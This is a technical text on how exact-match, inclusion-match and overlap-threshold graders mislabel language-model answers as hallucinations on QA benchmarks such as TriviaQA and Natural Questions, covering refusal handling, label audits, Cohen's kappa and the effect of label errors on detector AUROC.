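Wrong references in TriviaQA are rare overall but more common among the answers that a grader rejects. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes a manual check of two groups of 50 questions. The first group had no wrong references. The second group had 25 answers graded correct and 25 graded incorrect, and three of the answers graded incorrect had wrong references. That is 3% of all the questions checked but 12% of the rejected answers in the second group, although three cases are too few for a firm rate. Five more of the 100 references were incomplete because they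 left out other answers that should have counted.

Ho and colleagues found many more wrong references in four reading-comprehension datasets, including HotpotQA, and discarded 39 of 200 questions because of them. Their sample was probably not typical, however. None of Llama 3.1 70B's answers to the remaining 161 questions exactly matched a reference, yet the same model had exact matches on 61% of all questions in Quoref, one of the four datasets. The sample therefore seems to over-represent exact-match failures, where wrong references are bound to be more common.

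Other reference answers were correct when the dataset came out but are now out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) searched the web for current answers to the questions whose answers change over time. As of July 2025, 37% of the reference answers to these time-sensitive questions in TriviaQA, and 24% in Natural Questions, no longer matched the answers they found. Across eight models, current answers were marked wrong because the reference was outdated on 9% to 20% of the time-sensitive questions in TriviaQA and 10% to 24% of those in Natural Questions.

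These rates do not apply to the datasets as a whole, because most trivia answers never change. They are also somewhat inaccurate, because the search procedure retrieved an accurate answer only about 90% of the time in a manual check. The comparison between models is more informative. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfair penalties on both datasets. A model that knows more about recent events gives more correct answers that an outdated answer key marks as wrong.

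### What inclusion matching fixes

Strict exact match rejects every answer in the table below, although people would accept them all.

| Reason for the mismatch | Reference | Right answer | Inclusion match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | Italian | Italian is the official language of Italy | accepts | 0.29 |
| Added word | Gospel of Luke | in the Gospel of Luke | accepts | 0.86 |
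| Added unit | 38 | 38 years | accepts | 0.67 |
| Finer date | 1960 | July 4, 1960 | accepts | 0.50 |
| Dropped word | ordinary citizens | citizens | rejects | 0.67 |
| Longer name | Kate Mulgrew | Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew | rejects | 0.33 |
| Coarser place | in Pawtucket | Rhode Island | rejects | 0 |
| Unlisted example | Des Moines | Kansas City | rejects | 0 |
| Other reading of the question | Ayesha | Elizabeth Debicki | rejects | 0 |
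| Wrong reference | K'iche | Mestizos | rejects | 0 |

Inclusion match and an overlap threshold each accept some right answers that the other rejects. Inclusion match accepts the full sentence, which falls just below an overlap cut-off of 0.3, while that cut-off accepts the dropped word and the longer name. Both methods reject the answers in the last four rows, which have no words in common with the reference. Accepting those requires more references, or a grader that can use facts such as Pawtucket being in Rhode Island.

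*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared exact match and inclusion match with human grading on closed-book TriviaQA. Nine models, among them GPT-4 Turbo and several versions of Llama 2, answered 400 questions after seeing five short examples, and people graded the answers. The paper reports agreement as Scott's π, which corrects for chance agreement and is scaled here so that 100 is perfect. Individual human graders scored 96 against the human majority. Exact match scored about 32 against human grades and inclusion match scored 64, which closed half the gap between exact match and individual human graders. Both rules ignored capitalisation but not punctuation, so fuller normalisation would have raised exact match's score somewhat.

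Two smaller checks found inclusion match closer to human judgement. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) rejects exact match because of sentences like the one about Italian, and labels answers to short factual questions by inclusion instead. A manual check of 750 answers in five languages found these labels correct more than 95% of the time in English and more than 88% in the other languages. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025), a study of attacks on factual recall, reports no errors in 200 inclusion-match labels. The models in that study were told to give short, exact answers, and replied "York", for example, when asked where Judi Dench was born. No right answer in that sample was an alias missing from the references. With that prompt and those questions, strict exact match might have done nearly as well.

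Writing references as regular expressions, patterns that can each match several strings, also makes them more flexible while the grader remains a string program. For example, `(Mt\.?|Mount) Everest` matches "Mt Everest", "Mt. Everest" and "Mount Everest". Kamalloo and colleagues tested this idea on CuratedTREC 2002, which has 444 questions from an old research competition and uses regular expressions as references. They ran seven of their 12 systems on it and judged 1,872 distinct answers by hand.

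On CuratedTREC, human judgement raised accuracy by an average of 9.9 points over regular expressions, compared with 24 points over exact match on NQ-Open. The regular expressions are probably not the only reason for the smaller gap, because the people who prepared CuratedTREC had already removed ambiguous and outdated questions. The remaining error was still large enough to change which system ranked first. The best system from the 2002 competition scored 88.1% by regular expression, higher than either version of InstructGPT, but under human judgement both versions beat it, by two and three points.

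### Why the dataset matters

The same model and matching rule should produce fewer false hallucination labels on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions or HotpotQA, because TriviaQA's alias lists often contain the variant the model uses, while the other two datasets have few aliases or none. PopQA also lists accepted forms of each answer, and Chauhan grades it by searching the output for any of them. Quiz writers also give TriviaQA's questions enough clues to single out one answer, unlike the people who typed the search queries in Natural Questions.

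Aliases don't help with every question, even in TriviaQA. Numerical answers have none, and when an office changes hands, every alias still names the former holder. The studies above also don't prove that TriviaQA labels are better overall, because they used different models and graders, and because a long alias list gives a wrong answer more chances to match.

Differences in grading can go unnoticed when a paper reports several datasets in one results table. Goldshtein and colleagues accepted any alias of the answer on TriviaQA but only a single reference string on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. A detector's lower score on Natural Questions or HotpotQA could therefore come partly from poorer labels.

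### Better models and the share of false labels

Researchers still use exact match on current models. For example, *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) asks the model for a short answer and measures factuality by exact match on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Recent evidence on how well this works is more limited than the evidence from 2023. Ho and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.22 between exact match and human judgement for eight open-weight models, but their models had passages to read, and the number comes from the same sample that seems to over-represent exact-match failures.

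As a model becomes more accurate, a larger share of the hallucination labels it receives are false, even if the grader gets no worse. Suppose a grader rejects 5% of right answers and never accepts a wrong one. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, the grader issues 43 hallucination labels, of which 3 (7%) are false. *ECUAS$_n$* (2026), a paper on scoring models' confidence, lists an error rate of about 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on TriviaQA. At that rate, the same grader would issue about 11 hallucination labels per 100 questions, of which nearly 5 (44%) would be false.

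## Wrong answers marked correct, and answers that decline

The grader in that last example never accepted a wrong answer. Strict exact match almost never accepts one, but inclusion match and overlap thresholds accept some. Each wrong answer they accept is a hallucination labeled as correct, so if a detector rightly flags it, the test counts a false alarm.

Answers such as "I don't know" neither make a false claim nor answer the question, so they fit neither of the label's two values. Some published studies have labeled them as hallucinations and others as non-hallucinations.

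### How wrong answers pass

Inclusion match can find a short reference inside an unrelated word. Some HotpotQA questions have "no" as their reference. Those two letters occur in "not", "know", "another" and "November", so the script accepts both "I do not know" and "Yes, both are known for their novels" as correct. Similarly, a reference of "38" matches "1938". Aliases add to the risk. If the list for the United States includes "US", a script that ignores capitals will find it in "Russia" and "Australia".

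Requiring a word boundary on each side of the reference prevents these matches. It doesn't help when a wrong answer contains the reference as a separate word, as "In 1993, not 1995" does, or when a model offers several candidates. The answer "1993, 1994 or 1995" contains the year of Jordan's return, but a user who reads it still doesn't know which year is correct.

Orgad and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring the correct answer to appear before any incorrect alternative. This only works if the script has a list of incorrect alternatives. One of their datasets, Winobias, provides two options per question, because the model has to decide which of two professions in a sentence a pronoun refers to. TriviaQA stores no wrong answers, so there the rule presumably just checks whether the correct answer appears. The rule can also reject correct answers because of word order, such as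 "Not the developer but the designer" when the designer is correct. Orgad and colleagues checked their labels by hand and judged the rule accurate in almost all cases. The exception was Natural Questions with passages supplied, where it rejected right answers and they switched to an LLM judge.

Comparison questions, which are common in HotpotQA, can lead the model to repeat both options. Suppose the question is whether Rome or Madrid is further north, and the reference is "Rome". Inclusion match accepts both "Rome is further north than Madrid", which is true, and "Madrid is further north than Rome", which is false. A model that guesses at random but answers in full sentences like these would score 100% on such questions. Token F1 also gives both sentences the same score, 0.29, because they consist of the same six words. A cut-off of 0.3 therefore labels both as hallucinations.

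Overlap thresholds also pass wrong answers that inclusion match would catch. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detectors, cites a question about how many episodes are in season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy*. The reference is "24 episodes" and the model answers "23 episodes". The shared word "episodes" gives the answer a ROUGE-L of 0.5, well above the usual cut-off of 0.3, even though that word carries no information and the number is wrong.

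A longer answer can also contain an error in a detail the question didn't ask about. "In 1995, with the Lakers" names the wrong team, since Jordan returned to the Chicago Bulls. This is a hallucination by the standard of Valjakka and colleagues, but inclusion match marks the answer correct because it contains the expected year.

Finally, the reference answer may be wrong or out of date. A model that repeats NQ-Open's error about K'iche, or still names Karen Bradley as secretary of state for Northern Ireland, is marked correct even under strict exact match. Models trained on older text or on the dataset's own answers are most likely to be marked correct this way.

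None of the outputs in this table correctly answers its question, and strict exact match rejects all but the last.

| Problem | Reference | Output | Inclusion match | Inclusion with word boundaries | Token F1, cut-off 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match inside a word | no | I do not know | accepts | rejects | rejects (0) |
| Alias inside a word | US | Russia | accepts | rejects | rejects (0) |
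| Several candidates | 1995 | 1993, 1994 or 1995 | accepts | accepts | accepts (0.40) |
| Both options repeated | Rome | Madrid is further north than Rome | accepts | accepts | rejects (0.29) |
| Shared filler word | 24 episodes | 23 episodes | rejects | rejects | accepts (0.50) |
| False added detail | 1995 | In 1995, with the Lakers | accepts | accepts | accepts (0.40) |
| Faulty reference | K'iche | K'iche | accepts | accepts | accepts (1.00) |

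### Grading text that the user would never see

Most of these problems can affect the labels that Goldshtein and colleagues used to test GURI. Their script looks for the reference answer anywhere in the 100 tokens of each open-weight model's output, including any text after the end marker, and it doesn't check for word boundaries.

The forced continuation creates a source of error that ordinary inclusion matching doesn't have. Suppose the model answers the Jordan question with "1994" and emits its end marker. A chatbot user would see only that wrong year, but the script forces the model to continue, and it might add a summary of Jordan's career that mentions 1995. The script then finds "1995" and labels the response factual. The extra text also makes accidental matches more likely for short references. If the reference is "no", almost any 100 tokens of English will pass.

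Goldshtein and colleagues acknowledge that a match found only in the continuation was enough for a factual label, that short reference answers could match inside unrelated words, and that a factual label did not mean every claim in the response had been checked. On Natural Questions, where they supplied passages, a model could also get credit for repeating the answer string from the passage without answering the question. They took the matching rule from earlier detector papers, including the one that introduced LOS-Net, so its weaknesses extend beyond this study.

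The study did not measure how many labels would change if generation stopped at the first end marker. Checking this would take little work. A researcher could cut the stored responses at the marker and grade them again, because under greedy decoding the tokens before the marker are the same whether or not the model is forced to continue. Retesting the detector would take more work because the detector, like the grader, received all 100 tokens. The labels and the detector's input are therefore based on the same text, but a detector in a real chatbot would receive only the part before the marker.

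On the TriviaQA test questions, the script labelled 60.2% of answers from Llama-3.2-3B factual and 58.7% of those from Gemma-4-12B, even though Gemma has about four times as many parameters and larger models usually recall more trivia. Accidental matches may have raised Llama's percentage more, or Gemma may have written longer introductions and reached the 100-token limit before giving its answer. The percentages alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

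### How often wrong answers pass

Researchers have studied right answers marked wrong more closely than wrong answers marked correct. Kamalloo and colleagues, for example, sorted 493 rejected right answers by cause. The few published figures on wrong answers marked correct mostly either concern overlap thresholds or are totals in which the two kinds of error can cancel out.

Valjakka and colleagues give the clearest counts. They cover 900 answers, 300 from each of three models, to questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA, whose questions can lead models to repeat common misconceptions. For each model, they chose the ROUGE-L cut-off whose labels best matched their main annotator's.

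| Model | Best cut-off | Hallucinated, according to the annotator | Of these, marked correct by ROUGE-L | Right answers marked as hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.06 | 134 | 70 (52%) | 15 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 114 | 44 (39%) | 27 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.03 | 153 | 83 (54%) | 6 |

The best cut-offs are so low because the models wrote long answers. At 0.03, an answer of up to 65 words passes if it shares a single word with a one-word reference. This cut-off accepts nearly all of Mistral's right answers, but also more than half of its hallucinations. The usual cut-off of 0.3 would accept fewer wrong answers, but it would reject most right answers of this length.

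These rates do not apply directly to inclusion match, which requires the response to contain the whole reference answer. They also depend on the strict standard that Valjakka and colleagues set for annotators. Some of the 197 answers counted as wrongly marked correct may be right except for a false detail, and a more lenient annotator would have accepted them.

*The Illusion of Progress* provides data for a rough lower bound on how often ROUGE-L accepts wrong answers at the 0.3 cut-off. It graded the same answers with ROUGE-L and an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, across two models, three datasets and two prompts. ROUGE-L accepted fewer answers than the judge in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD questions without their passages and with five solved examples in the prompt, where ROUGE-L accepted 22.0% of the answers and the judge 18.3%. So at least 3.7% of all answers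 in that combination, about one in six of those ROUGE-L accepted, were rejected by the judge but accepted by ROUGE-L. Some of these may have been right, because the judge also makes mistakes.

String matching can mislabel individual answers even when its overall accuracy figure agrees with human grading. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared the two methods on five question-answering systems, some of which searched for documents. For one system on TriviaQA, both methods put accuracy at 76.7%. String matching probably accepted as many wrong answers as it rejected right ones, since a right answer can be phrased in so many ways that it is unlikely to have made no mistakes. On Natural Questions, string matching scored every system 5 to 20 points lower than people did, so it marked more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. The comparison leaves out one source of wrong answers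 marked correct, because the dataset's creators removed questions with outdated reference answers, as *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment* (2024) notes.

Short answers leave much less room for these errors, because a name on its own can't contain a negation, a second candidate or a false detail. *Injecting Falsehoods* checked 200 short answers and found no grading errors, which suggests that the true error rate for that prompt and those questions is below about 1.5%.

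### Four ways to label a refusal

Detector studies treat refusals in at least four ways.

Goldshtein and colleagues have no separate test for refusals, so a refusal counts as a hallucination unless it happens to contain a reference answer, in which case it counts as factual. "I don't know whether Rome or Madrid is further north" would therefore be marked correct. A model that declines and then has to fill 100 tokens may also mention the reference answer in the remaining text.

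In *The Illusion of Progress*, the judge sorts answers into correct, incorrect and refused, and the researchers deliberately count refusals as hallucinations.

Orgad and colleagues exclude refusals because they consider refusals easy to classify as incorrect. They also drop responses from which they can't extract a specific answer, which removes evasive replies.

*CHORD* uses GPT-4o to label each response as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, in which the model says that it does not know or lacks the information to answer. It then groups abstentions with correct answers, because its detector is meant to find fabricated or unsupported claims, and an admission of ignorance contains none.

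Suppose a model responds to 100 questions with 50 right answers, 30 wrong answers and 20 refusals, and the grader makes no other mistakes.

| Treatment of refusals | Used by | Hallucination labels | Answers kept | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated if no reference matches | Goldshtein and colleagues | up to 50 | 100 | up to 50% |
| Always hallucinated | *The Illusion of Progress* | 50 | 100 | 50% |
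| Excluded | Orgad and colleagues | 30 | 80 | 37.5% |
| Grouped with correct answers | *CHORD* | 30 | 100 | 30% |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row, but its hallucination rate ranges from 30% to 50%.

Refusals are sometimes common in practice. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Llama-3.1-8B declined 692 of 3,610 NQ-Open questions (19%) when the prompt included five solved examples, but only 139 (4%) without them. On TriviaQA, refusals never exceeded 2.5% for either model tested, so how they are treated matters much less there.

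On NQ-Open, how refusals are counted can also change which prompt looks better. If refusals count as hallucinations, Llama's hallucination rate is 71% with the examples and 57% without them. If refusals are excluded, the rates are 64% and 55%. If they count as correct, the rates are 52% and 53%, so the prompt with examples looks very slightly better. The examples made the model decline more often and answer correctly less often, while the share of wrong answers hardly changed.

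How to label refusals depends on what the detector is for. A detector that warns users about false statements should not flag "I don't know", so counting refusals as hallucinations would train the detector to flag them or reward it for doing so. If the detector is used to decide when to pass a question to a search engine or a person, a refusal is as good a reason to pass it on as a wrong answer. However, grouping refusals with correct answers would give a model that declines every question a hallucination rate of zero. Reporting the number of refusals separately lets readers recalculate the rate for their own purpose.

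Handling refusals in any way other than the default requires recognising them, which an LLM judge may not do reliably. *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, rejected one judge because it labelled refusals and omissions as hallucinations. The study then used Lynx-70B, a model built to detect hallucinations, but it also flagged refusals, and only 36% to 57% of the answers it flagged were hallucinations. To remove the rest, the researchers had GPT-5 sort every flagged answer into categories that separated refusals and omissions from contradictions and unsupported additions. The medical system answered from retrieved documents, so these error rates may not apply to closed-book trivia.

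Hedged answers are harder to sort than plain refusals. For example, "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1993" expresses doubt but also gives a wrong year. Under *CHORD*'s definition, the label depends on whether the judge decides that the model has committed to 1993. A string rule ignores the doubt and labels the response a hallucination.

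## Measuring how many labels are wrong

Published error rates vary too much for a researcher to reuse one. In Kamalloo and colleagues' study, about a quarter of the hallucination labels were wrong for one system and two-thirds for another. A researcher who has labelled 10,000 answers by string matching can instead estimate how many labels are wrong by having people check a few hundred.

### How to audit a set of labels

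The researcher draws one random sample from the answers labelled correct and another from those labelled hallucinated. A single random sample of the whole set would also give a valid overall error rate, but it may contain too few answers with the rarer label. If exact matching labels 90% of answers as hallucinated, a sample of 400 includes only about 40 labelled correct.

The researcher then shuffles the two samples together and hides the labels, because an annotator who knows that the program rejected an answer may look harder for a fault in it. The researcher should also hide the model's name, as Kamalloo and colleagues did. For *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), annotators saw one anonymised answer at a time, along with the question and the reference. For *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), a study of summaries with the source text supplied, adjudicators instead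 reviewed cases where language models disagreed with the original human labels. They often sided with the models when the models gave reasons and marked their evidence. The models may well have been right, but this design can't show whether their arguments were correct or only persuasive.

Annotators also need written rules for borderline answers. Thakur and colleagues told theirs to reject "December" when the reference is "December 20", and to accept extra information unless it is false or contradicts the rest of the answer. The annotators for *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* judged only the direct answer and ignored mistakes in any explanation after it. The audit should use whichever rule fits the errors the detector is supposed to find.

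Both studies had people grade against the reference answer, and *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* deliberately kept references with factual errors. Their human verdicts therefore show whether an answer agrees with the reference, which may be wrong. Annotators who can use a search engine will also catch wrong and outdated references. Thakur and colleagues let annotators mark answers they couldn't settle as "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect", and those answers went to further review.

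Checking answers by hand is manageable. Thakur and colleagues estimate that their main evaluations, which covered 3,600 answers, took ten hours of human time, or about ten seconds per answer. Looking up facts takes longer, but even at a minute per answer, one person can check 400 answers in under seven hours.

### A worked example

Suppose matching labels 4,000 of 10,000 answers correct and 6,000 hallucinated, and annotators check 200 of each.

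| Label from matching | Answers | Checked | Wrong labels found | Estimated wrong labels in the full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4,000 | 200 | 4 (2%) | 80 |
| Hallucinated | 6,000 | 200 | 70 (35%) | 2,100 |

The estimated number of real hallucinations is 6,000 − 2,100 + 80 = 3,980. The estimated hallucination rate therefore falls from 60% to about 40%, and about 2,180 labels (21.8%) are wrong.

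The last column reweights the audit by applying each sample's error rate to the number of answers the sample represents. Pooling the 400 checked answers would give an error rate of 18.5% (74/400) and a hallucination rate of 33.5%. Both are too low because answers labelled correct make up half of the audit but only 40% of the full set.

For a share p measured on n answers, the 95% margin of sampling error is roughly

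1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.35 and n = 200, this is 6.6 percentage points, so the share of false hallucination labels probably lies between 28% and 42%. The margin on the corrected hallucination rate combines both samples, each weighted by its share of the full set:

1.96 × √(0.6² × 0.35 × 0.65/200 + 0.4² × 0.02 × 0.98/200) ≈ 0.040

The corrected rate is thus about 40%, give or take 4 points, well below the original 60%. The simple formula works poorly when a sample contains only four errors. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative for small shares, runs from 0.8% to 5.0% for the share of false "correct" labels, or about 30 to 200 answers in the full set.

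Nearly all of the uncertainty in the corrected rate comes from the answers labelled hallucinated. Checking 335 of those and only 65 of those labelled correct would reduce the margin from 4.0 to about 3.4 points for the same amount of work. But the 65 would probably include only one or two answers wrongly labelled correct, too few to estimate reliably how common such errors are.

Annotators make mistakes too, and their mistakes matter most when few labels are wrong. If annotators wrongly reject 2% of right answers, they will find about four "errors" in 200 right answers that were all labelled correct. Rechecking only the answers where an annotator contradicted the label can lower the estimated error rate but never raise it, because nobody rechecks the answers where the annotator wrongly agreed with the label. Having two people grade every answer, with a third to settle disagreements, avoids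 this bias.

### Accuracy and Cohen's kappa

The matching labels in the example are 78.2% accurate. That figure alone doesn't show whether the grader is too strict or too lenient. Suppose the two error counts were swapped, so that 2,100 of the 4,000 "correct" labels and 80 of the 6,000 "hallucination" labels were wrong. Accuracy would still be 78.2%, but the real hallucination rate would be 80% instead of 40%. An audit should therefore report the error rate for each label separately.

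Raw agreement between two annotators can also mislead, because some agreement happens by chance. Two people who each mark a random 95% of answers as right, without reading them, will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the two careless annotators would score about 0.

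Kappa can also measure agreement between a grader and people. In the worked example, matching marks 40% of answers as correct and people accept 60.2%. Observed agreement is 0.782 and chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.602 + 0.6 × 0.398 = 0.48, so kappa is (0.782 − 0.48)/(1 − 0.48) = 0.58. *Replacing Judges with Juries* calls values above 0.8 strong and above 0.6 moderate, but notes that opinions differ.

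Annotators usually agree with each other at a kappa of about 0.8 or higher. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a comparison of 54 LLM judges, reports an average kappa of 0.80 between people on 1,994 items. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, kappa was 0.86 to 0.92 on Natural Questions and 0.97 to 1.00 on TriviaQA. The lower agreement on Natural Questions fits the greater ambiguity of its questions, which are search queries. If two annotators score far below 0.8, their instructions probably need revising before the audit is of much use.

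Kappa can be low when nearly all answers are of one kind, even if the annotators rarely disagree. Suppose two annotators each reject four of the 200 answers labelled correct, but have only two rejections in common. They agree on 98% of the answers, yet kappa is only 0.49. Calculating kappa over the whole shuffled audit sample reduces this problem. Kappa also doesn't show the direction of errors. It is 0.58 for the strict grader in the example and 0.50 for the lenient one, but a reader couldn't tell from these values which grader was strict.

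Thakur and colleagues switched from kappa to a similar statistic, Scott's π, because kappa calculates chance agreement from each grader's own rates of accepting and rejecting answers. If one grader rejects far too many answers, the calculated chance agreement falls, which partly offsets the resulting drop in kappa. Scott's π averages the two graders' rates first, and gives 0.56 in the example.

### Why a sample of disagreements is not enough

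Some studies check only the answers on which two automatic graders disagree. For *The Illusion of Progress*, for example, people checked 200 answers, all of which ROUGE-L and an LLM judge had graded differently. This saves effort, since every checked answer shows that one grader was wrong, but it can't give either grader's overall error rate.

Suppose ROUGE-L and a judge disagree on 3,000 of 10,000 answers. People check 200 of the disagreements and side with the judge on 160, so in that sample the judge is 80% accurate and ROUGE-L 20%. If those rates hold for all 3,000 disagreements, the judge is wrong on 600 answers and ROUGE-L on 2,400. Their overall accuracy also depends on the 7,000 answers on which they agree, which nobody checked. Both could be wrong on some of these, for instance because the reference is out of date.

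| Shared errors among the 7,000 agreements | Judge's accuracy | ROUGE-L's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 76% |
| 10% | 87% | 69% |

The judge is 18 points more accurate in both rows. A sample of disagreements can therefore show which grader is more accurate and by how much, but not how accurate either one is. Adding a random sample of the agreements and reweighting as before would let us estimate each grader's accuracy.

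Correcting only the disagreements also makes agreement rise automatically. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* reports that agreement between the language models and the human labels improved after adjudicators reviewed the conflicting cases. But each decision could only leave a conflict in place or resolve it in the model's favour, and no case of agreement could become a conflict.

### Exact and inclusion match against human verdicts

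Thakur and colleagues' closed-book TriviaQA scores put a minimum on the share of hallucination labels that are false. If a grader accepts a share a of the answers and people accept a larger share h, the grader rejected right answers that make up at least h − a of the total. It labels 1 − a of the answers as hallucinations, so at least (h − a)/(1 − a) of those labels are false. The table gives this minimum for four of their nine models.

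| Model | Exact match | Inclusion match | People | False hallucination labels, exact | False hallucination labels, inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, base | 46.8% | 50.8% | 62.5% | at least 30% | at least 24% |
| Llama-2 13B, chat | 0.3% | 46.3% | 56.5% | at least 56% | at least 19% |
| Llama-2 70B, chat | 36.3% | 59.5% | 72.3% | at least 56% | at least 31% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.3% | 70.0% | 91.5% | at least 80% | at least 72% |

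The chat version of Llama-2 13B produced one exact match in 400 answers, although its prompt asked for an answer in a few words. Inclusion match, which accepts any answer that contains the reference, fixed most of these mismatches but helped much less with GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo's remaining mismatches must have had causes other than extra words around the reference.

Inclusion match ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.67 for exact match. It can therefore be good enough for choosing the best model but still mislabel many individual answers, and a detector is trained and tested on those labels.

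*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* allows a fuller calculation because it reports both how many accepted answers were right and how many right answers were accepted. It used strict exact match for DPR+FiD, a retrieval system that gives short answers, and inclusion match for the other four systems. Those were Bing Chat, which also searched for documents, and three GPT models, which answered closed-book. The shares below follow from the paper's figures.

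| System | Natural Questions: false correct labels | Natural Questions: false hallucination labels | TriviaQA: false correct labels | TriviaQA: false hallucination labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR+FiD | 0.4% | 24% | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.5% | 31% | 0.2% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 4.0% | 41% | 0% | 33% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0.3% | 45% | 0.5% | 48% |
| Bing Chat | 2.4% | 46% | 1.3% | 49% |

For all five systems combined on Natural Questions, 1.9% of "correct" labels and 35% of "hallucination" labels were wrong, almost the same rates as in the worked example. These rates leave out some of the hardest cases, because the researchers had already removed 16% of the questions in the Natural Questions set, compared with 3% in the TriviaQA set.

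On TriviaQA, string matching was 90% to 92% accurate for every system and accepted about 90% of each system's correct answers. But 26% to 49% of its hallucination labels were false, depending on the system, and this share was highest for the two systems with the fewest real errors.

The paper contains two conflicting sets of human scores. On TriviaQA, one set gives ChatGPT-3.5 76.7%, the same as string matching, and the other gives it 84.5%. Only the second set fits the paper's detailed error figures. By that set, string matching accepted practically no wrong answers from this model and rejected about 9% of its right ones, so the two kinds of error did not cancel out. The second set also puts the gap between human scores and string matching on Natural Questions at 10 to 17 points.

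On TriviaQA, inclusion match scored GPT-4 Turbo 21.5 points lower than human graders did in Thakur and colleagues' study, but scored ChatGPT-4 only 8 points lower in the other study. The larger gap may be partly due to Thakur and colleagues' prompt, which asked for short answers, because a surname alone fails inclusion match when the references contain only the full name. Their script also left punctuation in place, which may have contributed. Since the same rule can have very different error rates on the same dataset, an audit should cover each combination of model, prompt and dataset.

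### Warning signs

An implausible share of hallucinations can point to a labelling problem before anyone checks an answer. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) labelled closed-book answers with a cut-off of 0.3 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap that ignores word order. This rule labelled more than 95% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to Natural Questions as hallucinations, and the researchers dropped them from the study.

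Suresh and colleagues consider high rates normal for models with at most 8 billion parameters that must recall a wide range of facts without documents. They say earlier work also found high rates on Natural Questions, which researchers generally attribute to the difference between models' training text and Google search queries.

Label error is probably a large part of the explanation. The same rule labelled only 26% of the same model's TriviaQA test answers as hallucinated. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, the earlier work they cite, human graders found systems only 10 to 13 points less accurate on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA. The much older Llama-7B did worse than the new model on TriviaQA but better on Natural Questions, where 77% of its test answers were labelled as hallucinated. In *The Illusion of Progress*, an LLM judge accepted 43% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to NQ-Open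 questions when the model was asked to be brief.

Long answers could explain the discrepancy, since an overlap cut-off rejects them even when they are right. But the prompt was the same for TriviaQA, where most answers passed. The model may have answered search queries at greater length than quiz questions, or the script may have had a bug. Reading 50 of the rejected answers would probably have shown the cause.

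A large drop in measured accuracy from a base model to its chat version is another sign of wrong labels. In Suresh and colleagues' TriviaQA test data, 43% of Llama-7B's answers were labelled hallucinated, compared with 85% of those from Vicuna-7B, which is the same model after further training on conversations. Such training can make a model lose some knowledge, but in Thakur and colleagues' four pairs of base and chat models, people scored the chat version only 6.5 to 16 points lower. Much of the gap between Llama and Vicuna therefore likely comes from how Vicuna words its answers. Suresh and colleagues kept these labels in their study, unlike the Llama-3.1 answers.

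A jump in accuracy when the prompt includes solved examples also suggests a formatting problem. In *The Illusion of Progress*, adding five examples to the prompt raised Mistral-7B's TriviaQA accuracy from 29% to 54% when graded by ROUGE-L, but only from 65% to 70% when graded by the judge.

If exact match and inclusion match normalise text in the same way, every exact match is also an inclusion match, so exact match can never give the higher score. But Thakur and colleagues list the base version of Mistral 7B at 59.5% by exact match and 57.3% by inclusion match, which suggests an error in a script or a table. They also give conflicting figures for how well exact match agrees with people. The main text implies a Scott's π of about 0.32, while an appendix gives 0.47.

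Dummy answers can reveal faults in the grading script. Thakur and colleagues tested LLM judges by replacing real answers with a reference answer, the word "Yes", the word "Sure" or a copy of the question. The same test takes minutes with a string grader. The grader should accept every reference answer, and the share of copied questions it accepts shows how often a model could pass by repeating the question.

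## What label errors do to a detector's measured score

A researcher who has audited a set of labels can work out how the errors affect a detector's AUROC. If the errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, every detector looks worse than it is, but the better of two detectors should still score higher, given enough test answers. If the errors are related to the scores, a useless detector can score higher than one that works.

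### Errors unrelated to the scores

Let p₁ be the share of "correct" labels that are right and p₀ the share of "hallucination" labels that are right. In the worked audit, p₁ was 0.98 and p₀ was 0.65. Let A be the detector's true AUROC and M the AUROC measured with the faulty labels.

M is the chance that a random answer labelled hallucinated gets a higher suspicion score than a random answer labelled correct. Each label may be right or wrong, so there are four kinds of pair.

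| The answer labelled hallucinated is | The answer labelled correct is | Share of pairs | Chance that the detector ranks the first as more suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | p₀p₁ | A |
| right | wrong | (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁) | 1 − A |
| wrong | wrong | p₀(1 − p₁) | 0.5 |
| right | right | (1 − p₀)p₁ | 0.5 |

The last column assumes that the errors are independent of the scores once we know whether an answer is right. In other words, the right answers that the grader rejected look no more suspicious to the detector than the right answers it accepted, and the same goes for wrong answers. Multiplying the last two columns, adding the rows and simplifying gives

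M − 0.5 = (p₁ + p₀ − 1)(A − 0.5)

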